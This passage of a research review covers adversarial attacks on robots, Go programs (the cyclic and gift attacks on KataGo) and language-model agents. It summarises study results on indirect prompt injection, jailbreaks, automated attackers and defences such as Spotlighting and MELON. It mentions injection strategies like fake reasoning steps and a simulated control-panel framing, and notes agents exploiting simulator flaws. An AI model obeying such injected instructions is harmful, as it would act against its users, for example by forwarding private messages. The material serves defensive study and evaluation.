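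Searching for harmful conditions, rather than drawing them at random, can also help real machines if the conditions are physically possible. Shi and colleagues' repaired ANYmal controller is one example. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for object shapes that make a robot arm fail. Their program moves a few points on a 3D model, keeps the shape plausible, tests it in a simulator and builds the next set of shapes from the most harmful ones. On a real arm, these shapes cut the success rate from 90% to as low as 22.5%. Further training on a harmful shape in simulation raised success on its real counterpart to as much as 90%.

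Goel and colleagues repaired the policy for one shape at a time, so their results give little evidence about shapes that the search didn't find. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (2026) addresses this problem for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Models retrained on a narrow set of simulated failures tended to move a real gripper towards fixed places. Those retrained on a diverse set moved it more consistently towards the target bowl, but succeeded slightly less often on the standard simulated tasks.

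*Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) likewise reports that robustness gained against a simulated adversary held on a real robot. He and Xu describe a larger gain from RialTo, a system that scans a real scene, trains a policy in a simulation of it and transfers the policy to the robot. Across eight tasks, that policy was more than 67 percentage points more robust than one trained only to imitate demonstrations.

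The most likely reason for these better results is that friction, object shape and position vary when a robot is at work. Precisely designed changes of two grey levels in every pixel occur only when an attacker makes them, and a network that uses capacity to resist them has less left for its task.

### Measuring how well a simulator predicts reality

Developers usually choose between defences by their simulator scores, which is sensible only if those scores predict real ones. Kadian and colleagues measured this with the *sim-to-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC). If model $i$ scores $s_i$ in the simulator and $r_i$ on the robot, then

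$$\text{SRCC}=\frac{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)(r_i-\bar r)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2}} ,$$

where $\bar s$ and $\bar r$ are the averages. This is the ordinary Pearson correlation. A value near 1 means that models which do better in the simulator also do better on the robot, and a value near 0 means that the simulator score is no guide. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) applies the same formula to objects instead of models, to check whether those that are hard to move in simulation are also hard to move in reality.

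Kadian and colleagues tested their nine navigation models with the simulator settings from a 2019 competition. The correlation between success rates in the simulator and on the robot (the SRCC) was only 0.18. Nearly all the models succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their success on the robot varied widely. For a score that also rewards short paths, the SRCC was 0.603, and 9 of the 36 pairs of models ranked in a different order in the simulator than on the robot.

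Part of the problem was that some models had learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator. When the simulated robot hit a wall, it slid along the surface, as characters do in many video games, and these models used the sliding to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped on contact. The team tested the simulator with sliding on and off at 11 levels of noise in the robot's movements, for a total of 22 combinations. Turning off both sliding and noise worked best, raising the SRCC to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score. Five pairs were still in the wrong order.

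These improved values are probably optimistic, because the team chose the settings and calculated the SRCC with the same nine models. With only nine models, an SRCC of 0.844 is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.97. Real robots move imprecisely, but the best result came with no movement noise, so the simulator's model of that noise was probably wrong.

### Small cars on real and virtual tracks

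Unlike the navigation tests, *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) included disturbances. It added them to 642 laps by small self-driving cars, half on a real track and half on a virtual copy. Three types of network steered the cars. Some disturbances were image corruptions, such as blur, fog and altered brightness, with 19 kinds at five strengths each. The other was a pattern designed to push the steering one way, which the software added to every camera image.

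| Disturbance | Laps in each setting | Failures, virtual | Failures, real | Left the track for good, virtual | Left the track for good, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image corruption | 285 | 197 | 206 | 152 | 191 |
| Designed pattern | 36 | 32 | 22 | 28 | 22 |

Image corruptions did less harm in simulation than on the real track, while attacks did more. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation made the car leave the track for good in 21 of 45 virtual laps and 36 of 45 real ones. Stocco and colleagues suggest that the pattern designed for the attack worked less well on the real track because real images are noisier and more varied than simulated ones.

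The ranking of the networks transferred better than the size of the failures. For both corruptions and attacks, the three networks ranked in the same order by average severity on both tracks, but the order for corruptions differed from the order for attacks. The DAVE-2 network performed best with corrupted images and worst under attacks, failing all 12 attacked laps on each track. Choosing a network for its resistance to attacks would therefore have ruled out the one that performed best overall with corrupted images.

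Three networks are too few to support a firm conclusion about rankings. Stocco and colleagues also trained a separate copy of each network for each track, so they compared designs rather than identical networks. Their most practical finding is a way to choose which tests to repeat on the real track. Of 86 tests that the cars passed in simulation, they failed 25 there. Repeating only the 42 tests in which the network's steering predictions had been less certain would have caught 21 of those failures.

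In a later experiment, the system that did better in simulation did worse in reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared a single network that steers by camera with a modular system that finds obstacles by LiDAR, a laser range sensor. Both systems drove a small car in simulation, in reality and in *mixed reality*, where a real car drives through a real room while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs failed.

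| Course | System | Simulation | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | Camera | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | LiDAR | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Unfamiliar room | Camera | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Unfamiliar room | LiDAR | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On the first course, the LiDAR system looked perfect in simulation and the camera system looked useless, but the camera system did better in reality. In the unfamiliar room, the camera system's failure did not show up in simulation at all. Perception caused the mismatch on the first course. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the LiDAR system's planner the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs in both settings. Mixed-reality tests reproduced the number of failures in every row, which suggests that keeping the real sensors in a test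 matters more than perfecting the simulated vehicle.

### Robot arms

For robot arms, some recent simulators predict real performance well. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) compared simulated scores for picking up objects with results from 752 real picking tasks, and found Pearson and Spearman correlations of 0.96 and 0.98. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for four policies at several levels of difficulty. In *H2RBench* (2026), the correlation was 0.971 for policies trained only on robot data and 0.894 when the training data also included many human demonstrations.

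*PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) reports a much less favourable result. For nine models, the Spearman correlation between simulated and real rankings was between 0.18 and 0.58, depending on the performance measure. Every model did worse in reality. The gap was largest for tasks that involve precise alignment or complicated contact, such as hanging mugs and inserting tubes.

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement, since a robot can pick up an object despite small errors that would make it fail to insert a tube. The choice of policies also affects the correlation. Good and bad policies are easy to distinguish in simulation, and a few such pairs are enough to produce a high correlation. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* notes that the Pearson correlation becomes unstable when policies have similar real success rates. The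 three high figures also come from teams that were validating their own simulators.

### When averages agree and worst cases don't

A high correlation between average scores is weak evidence about robustness, which often depends on the worst condition. In an invented example, a team tests four policies for a robot arm under four conditions. Each cell gives the percentage success rate in the simulator, then on the robot.

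| Policy | Ordinary | Cluttered table | Dim light | Wet object | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 / 90 | 85 / 90 | 80 / 80 | 85 / 20 | 85 / 70 | 80 / 20 |
| B | 80 / 80 | 75 / 75 | 70 / 65 | 75 / 40 | 75 / 65 | 70 / 40 |
| C | 70 / 75 | 65 / 70 | 60 / 65 | 65 / 10 | 65 / 55 | 60 / 10 |
| D | 60 / 65 | 55 / 55 | 50 / 50 | 55 / 30 | 55 / 50 | 50 / 30 |

The simulator's scores are within five points of the robot's except with wet objects, whose slipperiness it doesn't model. Average scores in the simulator and on the robot have a correlation of 0.99 and rank the policies in the same order (A, B, C, D), but the worst-case scores have a correlation of exactly 0. A looks safest in the simulator, where every policy does worst in dim light, but on the robot every policy does worst with wet objects, and A succeeds with them half as often as B.

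One inaccurate condition out of four barely affects the averages, but it determines every worst-case score on the robot. An automated search for failures can make this worse, because it looks for extremes and may find places where the simulator is wrong, much as the navigation models learned to slide along walls. The search may then report a failure that can't happen on the real machine and miss a real one.

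The worst cases in simulation sometimes match those on the real machine, as with the harmful shapes that Goel and colleagues found and the orientation errors that toppled ANYmal. In both examples, the simulator reproduced the relevant physics well enough. Correlations between average scores can't establish that the worst cases will match for a new machine. A team has to test the real machine under the simulator's worst conditions and under conditions that the simulator may have made too easy.

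*Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) offers a way to choose such tests without a simulator. It uses a generative model to edit images to show a new condition, then measures how unusual the edited images are for the robot's policy. It correctly predicted that changing the table's height would do much more harm than having a person stand nearby. But because it works from images, it would probably miss a hazard such as a wet object that looks dry.

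## What do trained opponents in simulated sports and Go reveal?

Most of the attacks on game agents described so far change what the agent observes. An adversarial policy instead influences the agent through actions that the agent has to respond to. Other drivers and pedestrians can influence a car this way by moving, but they can't add noise to its camera image or make a building vanish from it.

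### Training an opponent against a frozen victim

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, train one player in a two-player game to beat a fixed copy of the other, which they call the victim. At each step, both players act and the environment moves on:

$$a^{\text{vic}}_t \sim \pi_{\text{vic}}(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim T(\cdot \mid s_t,\, a^{\text{att}}_t,\, a^{\text{vic}}_t).$$

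The attacker chooses $a^{\text{att}}_t$, the victim's policy $\pi_{\text{vic}}$ supplies the other action, and $T$ determines the next state. Because $\pi_{\text{vic}}$ never changes, the victim is in effect part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, as the learned attackers did in the earlier MuJoCo tests. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, but it does need to play against the victim many times. Freezing the victim is realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop training it.

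In Zhang and colleagues' model of observation attacks, the agent acts on a false state. Here the victim sees the true state, which the attacker has helped create through legal moves.

### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against simulated MuJoCo figures that another team had trained through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each attacker trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many, and earned reward only for winning.

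In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of games, while a blocker trained as an attacker won 86% without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a sumo game, where falling means losing, the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but two other victims lost to it less often than to ordinary opponents.

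Unfamiliarity alone does not explain why the runner lost to a collapsed opponent, since opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games against it. To find the cause, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's actual position from the runner and showed it a fixed, typical one instead. The masked runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but it beat the attacker 99% of the time. The attacker had therefore been winning almost entirely by affecting what the runner saw, rather than by physically blocking it.

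This suggests that extra information about other agents helps in normal conditions but gives a hostile agent more to manipulate. Gleave and colleagues found some support for this in sumo between four-legged figures, where the attack did much worse. The victim observes 15 numbers for a four-legged opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. However, a four-legged figure is presumably also harder to topple, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of observing fewer numbers.

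Training the runners further against the attacker cut its win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the retrained runners, and these won at least as often as the first had. The new attackers won differently, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining may have removed the original confusion but left a more ordinary weakness.

These simulated athletes were clumsy by human standards, and better agents might not have such weaknesses. Go provides a test of that idea.

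### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues (not the team that tested traffic signs) trained attackers against frozen copies of KataGo. Each attacker started from random weights and faced early versions of KataGo before stronger ones. Like KataGo, it searches ahead, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

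The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger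 than any human.

The attacker plays poor Go and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific blind spot, which a person can learn to exploit too. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. For comparison, Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) describes a match in which the world's strongest professional received two extra stones and a time advantage to give him a roughly equal chance against KataGo.

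The attack also shows that an attack's success rate against other systems can be a poor guide to whether they share the weakness it exploits. Without retraining, the attacker won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Its search kept predicting KataGo's moves, which these opponents didn't play. People using the same idea could adapt, and they beat both programs as well as two others, FineArt and Sai. The weakness was therefore common to all five programs, even though this attacker rarely exploited it outside KataGo.

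### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began to defend the program against the cyclic attack by starting a small share of its training games from positions that occur during the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

The training on attack positions reduced the original attacker's win rate to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then retrained the attacker against the defended program, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence, and its win rate rose to 92%. It still captured a ring of stones, but in a slightly different shape. They also found an unrelated *gift attack*, in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. After KataGo's developer added examples of the gift attack to the training games,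 the attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0%. An updated cyclic attacker still beat the new version of KataGo.

The second defence was nine rounds of *iterated adversarial training*, in which KataGo and the attacker took turns training. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's total computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It set up another version of the ring. People find these versions similar and equally easy to counter, but KataGo did not generalise from one to the next.

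For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that KataGo used. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network may learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails for large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly the level of top professionals, but a retrained attacker still won 78% of games against it. The original attacker won 2.5%, though it had never faced a transformer. Convolutional networks are therefore not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program may seldom meet strategies it wouldn't choose itself.

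A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may do better. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. In 720 games that began with a ring already in place, the cyclic attacker beat a purely convolutional network 70.4% of the time and the mixed one 23.9%. But Ju and colleagues did not retrain the attacker against the mixed network, and each of the defences above also looked much stronger before Tseng and colleagues retrained the attacker against it.

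KataGo itself has since adopted transformers. In *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, the Go analysis service AI Sensei announces stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against cyclic attacks. Better average play is weak evidence of resistance to these attacks, because the transformer program in Tseng and colleagues' experiment became more vulnerable to the original attacker as its general play improved.

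### What extra search buys

A program that searches further ahead has more opportunity to notice a trap. The table shows how often attackers won at different search settings.

| Program under attack | Attacker | Games won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, undefended | Original cyclic attacker | 97% at 4,096 visits, 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attacker | 91% at 512 visits |
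| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic attacker | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New attacker | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 78% at 65,536 visits |

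Search helped in every comparison the table allows and almost eliminated the threat from the new attacker. The widely quoted 81% figure therefore holds only for a program with a modest amount of search. The attacker from the ninth round is better evidence that iterated training failed, because it still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. It had also used far more computation, about 26% of the program's total.

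Some attacks are hard to stop with search because the program must look so far ahead. A somewhat deeper search finds the loss in the gift attack, which comes a few moves after the mistake, but in a cyclic attack the decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture.

Extra search also takes time. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on a powerful home computer. A car or drone has to react in a fraction of a second, so its designers have much less room to improve robustness by adding search.

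### How cheap is it to retrain an attacker?

Researchers draw three main lessons from these experiments: an agent that is superhuman on average can still play badly in the worst case, defences tend to work only against the attacks used in training, and attackers can adapt with few resources. The evidence for the first two is strong within Go, and defences for language models show a similar pattern. Whether the third holds depends on what those resources are compared with.

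The 8% figure appears to compare about 1,450 GPU-days of retraining with some 18,400 GPU-days of KataGo's training after the defence began. Most of that training was on ordinary games, and fewer than 1% of games started from attack positions. The under-5% figure compares the new attacker's 1,401 GPU-days with 28,296, of which 21,681 went into KataGo before anyone tried to defend it. The new attacker used about 21% as much computation as the nine-round defence added, including the attackers used in that defence. Retraining an attacker against the vision transformer took 73% as much computation as training that program from scratch.

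Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. Attacking still takes much less computation than building a superhuman Go program. Tseng and colleagues conclude that a defence might work if it could train on enough different attacks, which would require a way to find them with less computation. One candidate is MADRID, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents as a fast way to find situations in which a policy plays badly, without training an attacker.

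Variety among attackers also matters when testing a defence. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 learned attackers that differed only in their training settings. The 5% of attackers that did the most damage overlapped little from one defence to another. A developer who reuses the attackers that worked best against an older defence may therefore greatly overestimate the robustness of a new one.

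### How far does the evidence from Go reach?

Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it should favour the defender. The program plays far better than any human, the attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and robustness need not conflict with playing well. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a plain-language account of the work, argues that the difficulty of defending Go programs suggests defence will be even harder in more complicated settings.

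Go also favours the attacker in ways that many deployed systems don't. The attackers could play an exact copy of the victim as often as they liked, and losing a game had no consequences. Someone trying to make a particular company's car crash can't practise on it thousands of times without a copy of its software or a good simulator. This protection is weaker if attacks developed on open systems also work on closed ones, as the cyclic attack did when people used it.

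It is also unclear whether other systems share the cause of the weakness. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs they attacked learned in much the same way, through self-play. If self-play caused the weakness, a driving system that learned from recordings of human drivers may have different weaknesses.

An adversary's success also means something different outside a zero-sum game. A perfect Go player would never lose from a winning position, so a player that does has made a mistake. On a road, however, a determined driver can hit even the best possible car. Tseng and colleagues offer a more useful standard, *human robustness*. A system fails it if, at some point, a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and, without hindsight, consistently achieve a substantially better outcome. KataGo fails because an amateur could escape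 the cyclic attack by capturing the stones inside the ring first. For cars, this standard would count only the crashes that an ordinary driver would have avoided.

Retrained attackers don't always win. New attackers failed to topple the walking robot ANYmal after Shi and colleagues repaired its controller. Those attackers could only alter a few signals within narrow physical limits, whereas a Go player can choose among hundreds of points on each move. Adversarial training may be more likely to succeed when the attacker has fewer options, although comparing one robot with one board game can't establish this.

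## Do language-model agents fail against adaptive attackers in the same way?

Language models learn mostly from human-written text rather than self-play, so attacks on them help show whether the lessons from Go extend to systems trained differently.

A language model reads a text and writes a continuation. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a command to send an email. The program carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues writing. By the end of a task, the text may contain the developer's rules, the user's request and dozens of emails, web pages or files. An attacker who can write to one of those emails, pages or files can hide an instruction in it, such as one to forward private messages. This is *indirect* prompt injection. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user and tries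 to make the model break its rules. Researchers call this a *jailbreak* when the aim is to get harmful content.

### How text differs from a game screen

An Atari attacker changes pixel values by at most some amount $\epsilon$. Text has no agreed equivalent of this limit. Adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence, while a whole new paragraph may change nothing that matters. What limits the attacker is where they can write:

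$$\max_{z\in Z}\;\Pr\big[a^{*}\mid r,\,u,\,d(z)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the developer's rules, $u$ is the user's request, and $d(z)$ is the outside material with the attacker's text $z$ inserted. The attacker looks for the text that makes the harmful action $a^{*}$ most likely. The set $Z$ contains every text that fits in the place the attacker controls, such as a product review or a comment in a file. Zhang and colleagues could prove for some *Pong* frames that no change within $\epsilon$ would alter the agent's action, but there is no obvious way to prove the same for a language model because $Z$ is so large and varied.

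A video game agent takes no instructions from the screen, so a false image can only misinform it. A language model receives instructions and data through one channel and has to tell them apart by their content. Databases had a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. Engineers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no equally reliable separation.

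An email containing a prompt injection is in some ways closer to an adversarial policy than to an observation perturbation. The agent reads the email exactly as the attacker wrote it, and sending email is an ordinary action in the environment they share.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

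Two automated attackers produced many of the attacks. In the *search attack*, a language model rewrites earlier attempts, eight at a time, using the target's responses and scores from a second model. The attack can query the target up to 800 times. The other attacker is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It gets five attempts per session and sees the target's response and a score after each one. Training updates its weights after every batch of sessions.

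Four of the defences are filter detectors. The simplest of the others only change the text the model reads. Spotlighting marks off the trusted parts with special symbols and tells the model to pay extra attention to them. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and travel tasks that comes with a fixed attack. The fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

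Results for individual models vary more. Each cell below gives the fixed attack's success rate, followed by the search attack's.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% / 100% | 0% / 75% | 35% / 100% | 5% / 96% |
| Spotlighting | 28% / 99% | 0% / 47% | 28% / 99% | 1% / 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% / 95% | 0% / 69% | 25% / 100% | 4% / 99% |
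| MELON | 0% / 89% | 0% / 71% | 23% / 95% | 0% / 84% |

The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama already trained against injection. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely affected even the fixed attack. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a defence, so it can't be used to compare defences. The search attack suggests that Spotlighting helped this model, although Nasr and colleagues expect an attacker with a larger budget to succeed against it too.

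MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama trained on known attacks, cut the fixed attack's success rate from the original model's 35% to 5%, but the search attack's only from 100% to 96%. The training did slow the search attack, raising the median number of queries before a success from 14 to 37. Two other training defences, StruQ and Circuit Breakers, failed every time against the attacker trained by reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues point out that all three learned from attacks prepared in advance. For image classifiers, only training that keeps searching for new attacks has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

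Attackers succeeded more often against the defence MELON when they knew how it worked. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise the material that the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the instruction to make it probably came from that material. With Llama, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON. When given a full description, the attacker soon wrote injections telling the model to ignore them when summarising, and its success rate rose to 95%. MELON also made Gemini less useful, since it completed 58% of ordinary tasks with the defence and 74% without it. Protection similarly reduced the ordinary performance of the robot that followed its operator.

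### Why people beat gradient methods

For image classifiers, simple programs such as PGD find attacks far more reliably than any person can. A person looking at an Atari screen cannot tell which of 28,224 pixel values to change by one grey level. With language models, skilled people are usually better at finding attacks than gradient methods.

A gradient describes the effect of an extremely small change, but text changes only in whole *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a model processes. A gradient method therefore has to calculate a direction, choose a token that lies roughly in that direction, and check whether the change helped. Small changes in wording can also have large and unpredictable effects, so the gradient is often a poor guide. One standard method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to write a 20-token passage. Such methods sometimes work, and one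 reached a 96% success rate against RPO, a defence that adds an optimised passage to the prompt.

Human attackers can use the meaning of the text, for example by presenting a harmful action as a step that the user's task requires. A model trained to be helpful finds this hard to refuse. The automated attackers that work best on language models are also language models, and they use the same kind of persuasion.

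Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Of the 29 scenarios attempted by both the participants and the search attack, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search attack succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. A single run of the search was therefore about as good as one committed participant, and much of the group's advantage probably came from its size and variety.

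Automated attackers also depend on a good measure of success. The attacker trained against StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times. This worked because models tend to echo repeated text, but it revealed little about the defence. Shi and colleagues' first attacker on the walking robot had a similar problem with its reward.

### What counts as an attempt?

Two large competitions seem to disagree about how often injections work. In spring 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents based on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, report success rates that range from a few per cent to nearly 100%, depending on what they count:

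| What the rate measures | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Single attempts (about 62,000 of 1.8 million) | 3.4% |
| User sessions, on average | 12.7% |
| Target behaviours triggered by one selected attack | 20–60%, depending on the model |
| Target behaviours triggered within 10 to 100 selected attacks | nearly 100% for most models |

The last two rows come from a benchmark of 4,700 successful attacks from the competition. Repetition alone would explain much of the difference. If each attempt had an independent 3.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 29% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 97% chance in a hundred. The benchmark attacks needed fewer attempts because they had already worked on at least one model.

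*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The rate was lowest for Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%, and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%.

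These percentages also depend on which attempts are counted. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attempts. The overall success rate among submitted attempts is 12.8%.

Models may have improved between the competitions even though the rates per attempt were similar, at 3.4% and 3.2%. The later competition used different models and scenarios, allowed only indirect injection and usually required concealment. It also gave attackers information they would rarely have in practice, including the conversation so far and the exact action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

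Attackers' success can also vary widely between tasks even when the rate per attempt is low. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, or about 320 for each of the 37 scenarios in the final results. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 30 scenarios would have had at least one success. Only 13 did, compared with all 37 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone who deploys an agent for one purpose therefore learns little from its average rate.

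### Attacks that work on robust models work elsewhere

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 competition showed the same tendency.

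This is probably because an attack that works on a robust model has passed a harder test. The exact rates are less certain, since 44 is a small sample and participants could adapt attacks that had worked on one model to another. If developers test a strong model with attacks that worked on weak ones, it can look almost invulnerable.

Of the collected attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro and 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody in the competition had attacked Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% measures only how often attacks designed for other models work on it. Leela Zero's results against the original KataGo attacker have a similar limitation.

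Some weaknesses are shared by many systems. One injection template, which presents the agent's situation as a simulation with a control panel, produced 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The cyclic attack likewise worked on five Go programs, but people had to adapt their play to each program, whereas the injection template needed only a few changed words.

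### Do larger models or longer reasoning help?

More capable models were only slightly more robust in the later competition. The correlation between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31, which could easily arise by chance with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2.

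Capability may matter more within a family of models. As capability increased, the attack success rate fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Even Haiku, the smallest, was more robust than most of the larger models from other companies. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability. Zou and colleagues came to a similar view in 2025 after finding that GPT-4.5, about ten times the size of GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

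Many models can also write out their reasoning before they act, but evidence that this protects them is mixed. Reasoning lowered the success rate of the collected attacks on Kimi K2 from 35% to 30%. Zou and colleagues found a marginal benefit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none for o3-mini. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, human participants attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning in five undefended scenarios. Reasoning lowered their success rate in two scenarios (from 28.8% to 10.7% in one) and raised it in three (from 2.9% to 12.8% in one). Participants could choose where to spend their effort, so these differences may partly reflect who attacked which version.

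Extra search helped KataGo more consistently than longer reasoning helped language models. A Go program can check each possible move against the rules of the game, but a language model that reasons for longer usually works from the same text that contains the injection. It also has no comparable rules for checking whether an instruction is genuine. Attackers can also put fake reasoning steps in the injection. This strategy had the highest success rate of the 27 in the later competition, although most of the models there had reasoning switched off.

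### What developers report about newer models

Attack success rates have fallen sharply but unevenly in developers' own tests during 2026. According to VentureBeat, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

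If every attempt on the screen-based agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have reached a 98% success rate after 20 attempts. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder to attack than others. The two rates after 200 attempts equal 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have included few scenarios.

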